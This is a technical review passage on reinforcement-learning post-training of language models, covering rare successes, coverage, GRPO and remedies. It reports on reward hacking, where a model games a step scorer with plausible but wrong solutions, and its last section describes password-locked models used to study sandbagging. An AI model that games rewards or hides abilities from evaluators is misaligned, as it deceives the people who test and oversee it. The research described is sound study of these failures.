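Randomness helps a search only if it has a reasonable chance of finding something good. T5 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so more than 10²² five-token answers are possible, and nearly all of them are nonsense.

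SFT alone reached a test reward of 0.537, and RL alone reached 0.116. Running RL after SFT raised the test reward to 0.544, so RL added very little on new questions. It added somewhat more on the training questions, where the reward rose from 0.493 to 0.537.

Better evidence comes from runs in which the researchers shortened the SFT phase, using 1% of the labeled inputs and 40% of the usual steps. NarrativeQA has 32,747 training questions, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), so 1% is about 330. The resulting model scored noticeably lower than one given full SFT, but it had far fewer low-spread inputs than the pretrained model. RL then brought it to 96% of the training reward that RL reached after full SFT. In these runs, RL produced much of the improvement itself, once a few hundred demonstrations had given it outputs to reinforce.

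### Unearned reward or an unfamiliar task

The difference between 0.116 and 0.544 on NarrativeQA is forgone reward only to the extent that the pretrained model could already answer the questions. The reward spread doesn't show whether it could, because ten attempts can all score low whether the model continues the story each time or tries to answer and fails. Only in the first case may the model have an ability that training has failed to bring out.

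The short SFT phase suggests that the pretrained model already had much of the ability. About 330 examples seem too few to teach a model to read stories, but they are plenty to show it that a question should be followed by a short answer. Because the reward measures overlap with a reference answer, a model could also gain a lot by learning the length and phrasing of the reference answers. However, RL then trained the model on all the questions and may have improved its reading too, which weakens the inference. Prompting the pretrained model with a few solved examples would have tested its ability more directly.

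A cleaner test uses demonstrations that contain no useful knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B on grade-school math problems. With RL alone, it solved 35.0% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts. They also ran the same RL after SFT on eight invented sums with wrong answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26, laid out in the required format. The result rose to 69.3%. The false sums can't have taught the model any arithmetic, so RL alone had missed about 34 points that the same procedure could reach from a slightly different starting point.

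With 32 attempts per problem, the model trained by RL alone solved 80.1%, which narrowed the gap to less than 10 points. It could produce a correct, properly formatted solution to most of the problems but did so unreliably, so it was forgoing reward it could have earned. However, rare success doesn't fully explain why RL stalled. Misra and colleagues report that the model initially solved 22% of problems on a single attempt. If every problem had that success rate, 86% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a success. The average may include many problems that the model almost never solved, or the poor formatting may have disrupted training in some other way. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes RL runs without SFT that hardly converged, and attributes their unstable updates and collapse to very low scores. In some of its runs the training reward rose while the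 success rate didn't, so the model was exploiting the scoring.

Better demonstrations didn't lead to better results after RL. Misra and colleagues got 60.7% with SFT on the full set of correct solutions, less than with the eight wrong sums. Across 361 SFT datasets with different kinds and amounts of error, accuracy after SFT barely correlated with accuracy after RL. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that after identical RL, models from stronger SFT checkpoints can score well below those from weaker ones. Misra and colleagues suspect that long training on detailed solutions narrows what the model tries afterwards. If so, SFT can remove one source of forgone reward while adding another, and a high score after SFT doesn't reliably show which has happened.

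Sometimes SFT must teach more than format for RL to work well. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) applied the same RL to two 3-billion-parameter models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. From similarly low scores, Qwen-2.5-3B rose to about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B to about 30%. Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches, and Llama rarely did. After SFT on examples with empty reasoning, Llama still reached only 30–35% with RL. After SFT on worked attempts that included checking and backtracking, it matched Qwen, even when every attempt in the SFT data ended in a wrong answer.

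It is harder to say whether Llama had forgone that reward. The demonstrations didn't contain the solutions, so the arithmetic must have come from the model or from RL. But the demonstrations, written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did show a way of searching. If Llama could already search this way but seldom did, the missing 30 points were forgone reward. If it learned the method from the demonstrations, the gap was partly due to inability. Llama almost never searched this way before SFT, which is consistent with both explanations.

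The case that models lack the ability to earn the reward, rather than forgo it, is stronger in specialized fields. *Cell-o1* (2025) trained a model on puzzles about labeling individual cells, and RL from the pretrained model stagnated at zero or negative reward. Early rollouts had both formatting errors and wrong labels, and the SFT phase that allowed RL to make progress supplied both the format and correct reasoning. For tasks based on health records, *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits a small SFT phase with adding essential medical knowledge. When a model lacks such knowledge, a large gain from SFT doesn't measure how much reward the model had been forgoing.

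## One target sentence and its starting probability

A model that earns no reward on tasks about health records or cell biology may lack the knowledge to do them. Clay and colleagues removed most of this doubt by running RL that rewarded models for writing one particular line from a film. Any modern language model can copy a 14-word sentence, so a model that earns no reward for this one is forgoing reward. They also changed how often each model wrote the line before RL began, so they could set the success probability *p* as well as measure it.

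### The film quote

The target was "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get", a popular version of a line from *Forrest Gump*. The researchers took four Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and made two altered versions of each. They raised the quote's probability in one version with SFT on film dialogue, using the target for a fifth of the lines and random lines for the rest. For the other version, they ran SFT in reverse, adjusting the parameters to make the target less probable. They then applied RL to both altered versions and to the unmodified model.

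An output that contained the exact sentence earned a reward of 1, minus up to 0.5 for extra text, and any other output earned 0. The deduction discourages a model from rambling until it produces the sentence. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the sentence.

| Model | Pushed toward the quote, before RL | Pushed toward the quote, after RL | Unmodified, before RL | Unmodified, after RL |
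|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% | 99.6% | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% |

The four models that reversed SFT pushed away from the quote all scored 0.00% before and after RL. Zero occurrences in 10,000 samples means the probability was probably below 0.03%, but reversed SFT may have driven it far lower.

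The unmodified Qwen2-7B's reward stayed flat for about 40 steps and then rose quickly to nearly the maximum. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, never wrote the target quote, even after RL. SFT raised the same model from 0 to 42.8%, and RL then raised it to 100%. SFT on the target alone could presumably have reached 100% too, but the researchers mixed in other lines so that the model wouldn't forget its other abilities. A model that imitated this mixture perfectly would write the target only a fifth of the time.

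### Failure or an unfinished run

In Clay and colleagues' table, Qwen3-1.7B is at 10.0% after RL with this reward, about twenty times its starting value, although they write that it failed entirely and its reward curve looks flat. In the two-answer calculation, a model that starts at 0.48% takes 205 units of time to reach 10% and only 13 more to reach 50%, so a model at 10% may be close to a rapid rise.

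The same calculation gives 34 units for a starting probability of 3.52%. If those 34 units correspond to the plateau of about 40 steps, Qwen3-1.7B would have needed roughly 250 steps and Qwen2-1.5B nearly 400. These estimates are rough because the models differ and the researchers published few details of their RL settings for this task.

A short run or too few sampled successes seems more likely than the KL penalty to have stopped Qwen3-1.7B at 10%. With eight rollouts per group, for example, 96% of groups would contain no success at *p* = 0.48%, compared with 75% at 3.52%. The KL penalty in the researchers' objective limits how far RL can multiply the odds, but RL multiplied Qwen2-7B's odds by about 27,000. If both runs used the same penalty, it would have allowed Qwen3-1.7B to reach about 99%.

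### A competition problem

The researchers repeated the experiment on a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. It asks how many pairs of integers (*x*, *y*), both between −100 and 100, satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into (4*x* − 3*y*)(3*x* + 2*y*). There are 51 pairs that make the first factor zero and 67 that make the second zero. The pair (0, 0) is in both groups, so the answer is 117. A solver who counts that pair twice gets 118.

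The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the reward was 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else. A version pushed toward the answer went from 26.6% to 85.9%, and one pushed away from it stayed at 0%. The unmodified model started at 3.92%, slightly above Qwen2-7B's starting point on the film quote, but reached only 10.2%. Each figure comes from 128 attempts, so 3.92% is about five right answers, and the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%.

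### Rewards for coming close

Clay and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing rewards with graded ones. For the quote, they used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. If *D* is the distance between the output and the target, and *n* is the length of the longer text, the reward is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

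The target has 68 characters. An output that stops after "chocolates" is 36 characters short, so it gets a reward of 0.47 instead of the 0 it would get under the original reward. Graded rewards create differences between failed attempts, which restores what Razin and colleagues describe as the spread in reward that the gradient depends on. RL can then make the better failures more common, and the full sentence is a smaller step from those.

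For the AIME problem, a 32-billion-parameter model read each attempt and checked it for five steps of the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later steps earned more because a model might otherwise stop after the easy ones. The right answer earned 1 regardless of the steps, and an answer of 118 earned 0.6. The researchers deducted reward for circular reasoning and for omitting the required answer format. They call both graded rewards "dense", although each gives only one score per finished attempt.

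| Unmodified model and task | Before RL | After RL, all-or-nothing reward | After RL, graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, film quote | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, film quote | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, film quote | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

The most impressive result is on AIME, where the unmodified model, trained with partial credit, did slightly better than the version pushed toward the answer, which reached 86.7%. Some of the unmodified model's solutions also took different routes from the one used in SFT. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found the same contrast when training video models on puzzles. An all-or-nothing reward was enough for mazes, which the model could often solve already. It gave little useful signal on Sokoban and FlowFree, where initial success was near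 zero, and credit for partly correct solutions helped.

Clay and colleagues conclude that RL with a sufficiently graded and accurate reward can teach behavior that the original model almost never produces. Their results support this for behavior that appears once in a few hundred attempts, but none of the models that started at zero ever produced the full quote or the right answer, even with a graded reward. The reward formula may partly explain this for Qwen3-8B. An output of 1,000 characters can earn at most 0.068, so if the model wrote long answers, they would all have scored close to zero.

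The AIME model that was pushed away from the right answer, 117, shows how a graded reward can stall. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, while its success rate stayed at 0%. The researchers interpret the rise as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also the most a model can earn without answering 117, and it can reach that either by completing all five steps or by answering 118.

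Edit distance has a similar weakness. The film's wording, "life was like", is two edits from the target and earns 0.97, so a model that produces it has little more reward to gain. Qwen3-1.7B trained to produce the quote ended up less accurate with edit distance than with the all-or-nothing reward, and the researchers suspect that edit distance gives too little incentive to be exact.

For both graded rewards, the developers also had to know the solution. They needed the target sentence to measure the distance to it, and a worked solution to define the five steps. With that knowledge they could have written a demonstration, as they did for SFT. Graded rewards are therefore most useful to developers who can recognize progress toward a solution they can't write themselves.

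More frequent checks can shorten the search much further. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyze a simplified language model with exactly one right answer per prompt. If only the whole answer is scored, the number of scored attempts a randomly guessing model needs grows exponentially with the answer's length. If a checker can test the partial answer after every token, the number of checks needed grows only linearly.

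### The coverage principle

A model's starting probability on one sentence is a simple case of coverage, which is how much probability the model already gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile that extends this idea to many prompts and answers. Let π be a distribution that gives good answers and π̂ the model. For any number *N* of at least 1,

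$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile is the share of good answers that the model produces at least *N* times less often than π does, so a lower value means better coverage. For the film quote, π always produces the target, so the ratio of π's probability to the model's is 1/*p*, or about 28 for the unmodified Qwen2-7B and 208 for Qwen3-1.7B. At *N* = 100, the coverage profile is therefore 0 for Qwen2-7B, the best possible value, and 1 for Qwen3-1.7B, the worst.

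*N* corresponds to the number of answers drawn in best-of-*N* sampling, which keeps the answer with the highest reward and involves no training. Chen and colleagues prove that this method succeeds when coverage is good at roughly that *N*, and that when coverage is poor, there is always some reward on which it fails. They don't prove the same for RL. They say the minimum conditions for its success are unclear, but cite evidence that it can fail without coverage, and the experiments with the quote add to that evidence.

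The training loss doesn't directly measure coverage. Pre-training and SFT minimize cross-entropy, the average of −log π̂(*y* | *x*) over the training answers. Apart from a constant that the model can't affect, this equals the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π̂). The coverage profile measures how often π/π̂ is very large. The average can be small even when a few ratios are very large, but a few very large ratios can also make up most of it.

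A low enough divergence does guarantee coverage, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\log N - 1}$$

for *N* greater than *e*. But the divergence of a whole answer adds up over its tokens. A model with a modest divergence of 0.1 per token has a divergence of 50 on a 500-token answer. The bound then says nothing until *N* exceeds *e*⁵¹, more attempts than anyone could make.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small transformer in which coverage became worse while cross-entropy kept improving. The model had to write a path through a graph. In 90% of the graphs, the path in the training data followed one rule for choosing among the valid paths, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The model could not tell the two kinds of graph apart. If it gives each rule's path a probability of 50%, its cross-entropy is 0.69, and the right path is half as likely as it should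 be in every graph. If it shifts to 90% and 10%, its cross-entropy falls to 0.33, but the right path in the less common graphs becomes a tenth as likely as it should be. The coverage profile at *N* = 5 then worsens from 0 to 0.1. This may help explain why better scores after SFT often failed to predict better results after RL in the experiments of Misra and colleagues.

Coverage can also be good when cross-entropy is terrible. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of a rare kind and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the set contains no answers of that kind. If so, the best-fitting model gives that kind a probability of 0, which makes the divergence infinite even though the model covers the other 99.9% of answers.

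Next-token training tends to produce good coverage. Making a training answer *N* times too rare lowers the model's log-likelihood by log *N*, so a model that fits the data well can't make many answers far too rare. When Chen and colleagues made the paths longer, the divergence grew in proportion to the length, but coverage stayed about the same.

### Losing coverage during RL

RL can fail even when the initial model has good coverage, because coverage changes during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a task on which the initial model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer. RL with exact gradients first makes that answer extremely rare before making it common again. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε, even though expected reward rises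 throughout training.

This can't happen with an all-or-nothing reward on a single prompt, where the expected reward is the success probability. It requires a graded reward that also gives other answers some credit. A common answer that is nearly as good can then become more likely while the best one becomes less likely. An AIME model that settles on 118 would be a practical example.

A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent the problem, because a penalty weak enough to permit large improvements is also weak enough to let the best answer become rare. Huang and colleagues recommend a strong penalty towards a reference model that developers regularly update to the latest version. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay for simplified models. The number of samples in their guarantee still grows in proportion to the number of attempts it takes the original model to produce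 the best answer, so a very rare answer still takes many samples to find.

### Why half a percent is not a threshold

Clay and colleagues say their results show a strict threshold for all-or-nothing rewards, somewhere between 0.5% and 3.5%. But in their AIME experiment, a model that started at 3.92% stalled, which counts against a general threshold. The evidence for the range also comes from a single target sentence, and none of the unmodified models started between 0.48% and 3.52%. The models below that gap also differ in size from those above it. Size can't be the whole explanation, because both small models learned the quote after SFT had raised their starting probability to 8% or 14%. However, SFT on film lines may have changed more than this one probability.

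The amount of training matters at least as much, because a longer run or larger groups would have sampled more successes and could have moved the apparent threshold.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that models could learn from much rarer successes. The task was to apply two to four operations in sequence to a five-digit string. Each operation either added three to the first digit or moved it to the end. An attempt earned reward only if every intermediate result was correct. After SFT on a few hundred examples, three small models had average success rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5% on new problems. After 150 RL updates, they reached 23%, 17% and 40%. The model that went from 0.3% to 17% was a version of Qwen3-1.7B, which had reached 10% on the film quote.

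These averages combine very different success rates on individual problems. If the model at 0.5% had the same chance on every problem, it would have solved 27% of them at least once in 64 attempts. It actually solved 9%, so its successes were concentrated on a few easier problems. RL could start with those, and the improvement could spread to others that used the same operations. The film quote has no easier version to start from, so a starting probability of 0.5% may be a greater obstacle there than on a varied set of problems.

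Even a measured success rate of zero didn't always prevent learning. Qu trained three models on the two operations separately but never on sequences that mixed them. None solved any of 150 new problems in 64 attempts at each. After RL, two of the models still solved none, but Gemma-3-1B reached 48%. According to its training logs, before RL it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were evidently enough for it to learn from.

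## Problems on which every attempt fails

Developers often train language models with RL on mathematics and programming because a program can check the result by comparing an answer with a key or running tests on the code. Many of these problems are too hard for the model at first, and many are still too hard after training. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) report in *VeriGate* that, before training, a 7-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 79.2% of the problems in DAPO-MATH, a mathematics training set. A full pass of RL lowered that share only to 77.5%. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which gets no signal from a problem until at least one attempt succeeds.

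### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

For each problem, GRPO samples a group of *G* rollouts from the current model, and the checker gives each rollout *i* a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

The result, *A*ᵢ, is the rollout's advantage, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage replaces *r* − *b*, the rollout's weight in the basic RL step. As in PPO, a clipping rule limits how far one batch can change any token's probability.

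If one of eight attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards give no gradient. A KL penalty still acts on such a group, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that this can make the model drift or even unlearn on hard problems. The failed attempts may also differ greatly in quality. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that in software repair, one failed patch can come from much better debugging than another, but pass-or-fail tests score them the same.

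Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure:

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

At *p* = 0.001, the chance that a group contains at least one success is about 0.8% with eight rollouts and 6% with 64. Developers therefore generate about 125 groups of eight, or 16 groups of 64, for each group that contains a success. Both come to roughly 1,000 rollouts, so larger groups don't reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a success.

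Dividing by the standard deviation makes the rare useful update larger. In the two-answer task, a group with *k* successes pushes the log-odds by √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, which is the standard deviation of its rewards. Without the division, the push is the square of that number. With one success in eight, the push is therefore 0.33 instead of 0.11, and with one in 64 it is 0.12 instead of 0.015.

But when *p* is far below 1/*G*, such a group appears with a probability of only about *Gp*. The expected push is then

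$$Gp \cdot \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G} = p\sqrt{G-1}$$

or about 2.6*p* with eight rollouts and 7.9*p* with 64. The division changes the multiplier, but an answer that is ten times rarer still gets a tenth of the expected push. The square-root push that Rad and colleagues derived would take several thousand rollouts per problem at *p* = 0.001.

The group mean adds a smaller distortion. A group of eight attempts with at least one success has a mean of at least 0.125, even if the true success probability is 0.001, so success looks more common than it is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that group-relative advantages are systematically too low on hard problems and too high on easy ones.

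### A reward of zero for 156 steps

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far harder than what the model could usually do, the checker gave no partial credit, and every attempt in every group failed. Verma fixed this by starting with an easier task and gradually increasing the difficulty. Verma recommends sampling some groups before any run and starting only if both successes and failures appear.

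The zeros alone don't establish Verma's conclusion that the model couldn't do the task at all. If each step had used a single group of eight, for example, the run would have contained 1,248 failures, which is compatible with a success probability of up to about 0.24%. A model with that probability could do the task and would be forgoing nearly all the reward.

In another of Verma's runs, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics had zero reward and zero loss on about 70% of its steps. Verma nearly stopped the run, but the average reward on the remaining steps was 0.48, and the model was steadily improving.

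### How many successes a run needs

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many useful groups a run needs to learn a rare action. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. They controlled how often the training games showed the switch from key to hammer, and so how often a model tried it before RL.

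RL learned the switch in 21 of 30 runs when it appeared in one in 23 such decisions, but in none of 90 runs when it appeared in at most one in 232. In those 90 runs, RL made the switch rarer, removing between a quarter and a half of its remaining probability, because the key usually worked and kept earning reward. So RL can widen the gap if a common behavior earns reward while a better one is too rare to appear.

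The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups with at least one hammer win, which the researchers calculated before training. The chance of learning the switch was 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. With four to eight times as many rollouts as before, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in one of 232 decisions, almost exactly as predicted. The earlier runs therefore failed because they had too little training.

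The figure of 35 changed with the learning rate and the model's size, so developers can't treat it as a constant for large models. If it held for a problem with *p* = 0.001, an even chance of learning would take about 35,000 rollouts. Splitting the same number of attempts into groups of 256 instead of 4 reduced the number of successful runs from 9 of 10 to 1 of 10. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain that a second win in the same group adds little. But their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so under the update rule a second win should count almost as much as the first. The optimizer's rescaling of large gradients may partly explain why it adds little.

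### Remedies with and without outside information

Some remedies use only the model's own rollouts and the existing checker. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical rewards and samples replacements, which keeps each batch full of useful groups but doesn't make successes on the hardest problems more likely. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how much weight each problem gets. The paper shows that GRPO's division gives as much extra weight to very easy problems as to very hard ones. In one run, 36% of the gradient went to problems the model already answered correctly at least 90% of the time, and under 5% to those it answered correctly less than 20% of the time. The new method caps the weight of easy problems, but it still gives no update when every attempt fails.

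Other remedies add information that the model's rollouts and the final check don't contain. Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints for problems on which all eight attempts fail. It is given the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The first model then tries again with each hint. The hint writer gets a higher reward if some of the new attempts succeed and others fail, and if the successful ones would also have been fairly probable without the hint. "Try factoring the left-hand side" is a good hint by this standard, but a hint that gives the factors reveals too much of the solution.

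In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) use a curriculum that adjusts problem difficulty as the model improves. They sample up to 256 attempts per problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. They then fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to just 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what it can solve, run GRPO, and repeat the cycle twice. A plain progression from easy to hard, like Verma's, needs easier problems but no teacher.

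Another approach is to score the steps of a failed attempt. Agrawal and colleagues do this with a process reward model, a network trained to judge reasoning steps, but only when every attempt in a group has failed. Each step gets credit for its own score and the scores of the steps after it. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) avoids a learned judge by using formal proofs, where software verifies each step and counts the goals still to be proved. An attempt that reduces three goals to one then scores higher than an attempt that leaves all three.

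In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a large language model to compare attempts in pairs whenever a group's rewards are identical. For tasks with many actions, *VH-GPO* (2026) has a teacher take over from a failed attempt and finish the task. The method then looks for the earliest point on the teacher's path from which the student can succeed alone. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) also mentions methods that use the correct answer to revise failed attempts.

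| Remedy | What it adds to rollouts and the final check | Plain RL | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights (Hernandez and colleagues) | Nothing | 50.9% on DeepMath | 51.8% |
| 4–8 times more rollouts (Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues) | Nothing | No run learned the switch | 15 of 20 runs did |
| Hints (Xia and colleagues) | Reference solutions | 21.9% (3B model), 41.1% (7B) | 24.6%, 44.2% |
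| Curriculum (Cai and colleagues) | 20 teacher solutions per round | 0.5 points fewer problems solved within 256 attempts than before training | 9.8 points more than before training |
| Learned step scores (Agrawal and colleagues) | A trained step scorer | 24.8% (1.5B), 42.0% (7B) | 27.8%, 43.6% |
| Verified proof steps (Li and Shi) | A check on every step | 7.0 iterations to reach 90% success | 4.4 iterations |
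| Pairwise judging (Zhou and colleagues) | A judge model | 46.3% | 53.9% |

These gains aren't directly comparable, because the models and tests differ and most of the comparisons don't use equal computation. With hints, each training step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long, and plain GRPO might also have improved with the extra time. Pairwise judging halved the number of rollouts per step, but the main judge had 685 billion parameters, while the trained model had only 8 billion. The judge also ranked groups in which every attempt succeeded, so some of its gain came from problems the model could already solve.

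Step credit helps only if some failed attempts get further than others. Li and Shi also tried rewarding software repairs by the share of hidden tests they passed, but no attempt passed any, so every attempt still got the same score. Their theorem-proving runs ended near 100% success with or without step credit, except for four runs without it that broke down during training. Step credit made training more reliable and shortened the period during which the model forwent reward.

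### When the step scorer replaces the checker

Agrawal and colleagues also tested relying on the step scorer all the time. They replaced the answer check with a single reward for the whole attempt, calculated by multiplying the scorer's step scores. During training this reward rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended at 31.2% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, compared with 71.1% after ordinary GRPO. It had learned to write orderly, step-by-step solutions that the scorer rated highly despite basic errors. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing the intended task.

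When the researchers used the same combined score only on groups that had failed completely, the model recovered to 71.0%. Another step scorer, not used in training, also rated the hacked solutions far below those from *VeriGate*. The damage depended on the model. The 7-billion-parameter version scored almost the same on GSM8K with the scorer alone (92.0%) as with the checker (92.3%). Even the safer method made little progress on a set of especially hard problems that still earned no reward after a pass of GRPO.

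### Telling inability from forgone reward

When every attempt fails, the model may lack the ability or may have it but rarely use it. Faulty measurement can produce the same result. Verma tested a model with a limit of 512 tokens, which cut off its reasoning before it reached an answer, so the scoring program took an intermediate number as the answer. With reasoning mode off, a higher token limit and stricter scoring, the trained model scored 90.5% and the original model 89.5%.

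A tight length limit can make a model fail problems it is able to solve, even when the scoring works. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from. On problems where RL had helped under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the original models scored 44% and the RL models 68%. With about 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80% on the same problems, so they had been able to solve most of them but ran out of tokens under the shorter limit.

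Sampling many attempts tests whether the model can produce a solution at all. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts each, and 23.5% of them on a single attempt, which is good evidence of forgone reward.

Even 256 failures in a row don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since they are compatible with a success probability of about 1%. Successes can also mislead. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Even one sound solution in 256 attempts doesn't show that the model could produce it reliably, because the model may not be able to tell it from the other 255 attempts.

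Changing the prompt can reveal an ability more cheaply, but a hint may supply the part the model was missing. Xia and colleagues derive a bound that helps here. For each successful attempt with the hint, they take the logarithm of its probability with the hint and subtract the logarithm of its probability without it. If the average difference is ρ and the success probability with the hint is *p*ₕ, the probability without the hint satisfies

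$$p \ge p_h\,e^{-\rho}$$

If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ is 5, it succeeds at least 0.34% of the time without the hint, which is often enough for RL to find successes in a few hundred rollouts. If ρ is 50, the lower bound is practically zero, and the hint may have supplied the essential part of the solution. For training, the researchers divide ρ by the length of the solution, so the score they give a hint doesn't guarantee this bound.

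Brief fine-tuning is most informative when the model could learn little from the demonstrations, as with the eight false sums that Misra and colleagues used. The teacher solutions that Cai and colleagues used show whole lines of reasoning, so an improvement afterwards could be new learning. A model that deliberately hides an ability could fail the sampling and prompting tests.

### Whether RL teaches new abilities

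If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, everything it gains was forgone reward. Whether RL does only this is still debated, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). The main evidence that RL adds no new abilities is a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that RL models do better on a single attempt, but that the original models solve more problems when both get hundreds of attempts.

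Yang reaches a similar conclusion by dividing the gain on a single attempt into three parts: finishing within the length limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the original model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Eight attempts is a lenient test of novelty, since a model with a 10% chance of success fails all eight 43% of the time. Yang also resampled or read the solutions to 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and confirmed 3.5% of them as new. However, all 20 models were trained from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning, so RL may have had less to add.

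The other side cites abilities that models build from skills they already have. Qu describes experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions separately but never saw one applied to the result of the other. RL taught them to combine the two, and they could then combine functions in new settings. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw a similar effect in the puzzle games. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching to that tool for that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned to switch tools for the other types.

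Cai and colleagues report the largest change on ordinary mathematics problems. Across five models, 538 test problems had no success in 256 attempts before training, and 226 of them had at least one afterwards. Another 38 problems went from at least one success to none, so the net improvement was 188. Some of these changes will be due to chance, and some of the improvement is due to the teacher's solutions rather than RL. Formatting or length limits may also have held the models back before training. One of the five, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, solved only 15% of the MATH500 test problems on its first attempt, whereas the smaller reasoning models in Yang's study got at least 85% right when they finished.

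Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an ability. Suppose a model can do every step of a solution but never puts them together until it is trained with RL. RL has given it a new ability if ability means having solved the whole problem, but has recovered forgone reward if ability means having the necessary skills. On either definition, RL needs some successful attempts among the training problems, and learning from these can help the model with problems on which every attempt failed. But Qin and colleagues, in work that Qu discusses, found that RL mainly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they already knew, while weak planning still kept them from solving unfamiliar problems.

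## Models built to hide an ability they have

Researchers can be sure that a failing model has an ability if they cause the failure themselves. They take a model that can do a task and train it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password measures the model's ability, the score without it measures its ordinary performance, and the difference is the forgone reward.

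In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models to find out which training methods recover the hidden ability. They were concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, perhaps so that a safety test underestimates how dangerous it is. A developer who suspects sandbagging has no password to try, so the researchers tried to recover the ability without the password.

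### Building the lock

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. The prompt can ask the model to translate French like a professional, for example, but it can't supply the capability by including a French–English dictionary. The capability is hidden from a developer who doesn't know such a prompt.

To create a hidden capability, the researchers collected good and poor answers to the same kind of problem. They used SFT to train a model to give the good answers when a password stood before and after the problem, and the poor ones otherwise. Their default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The result is approximately

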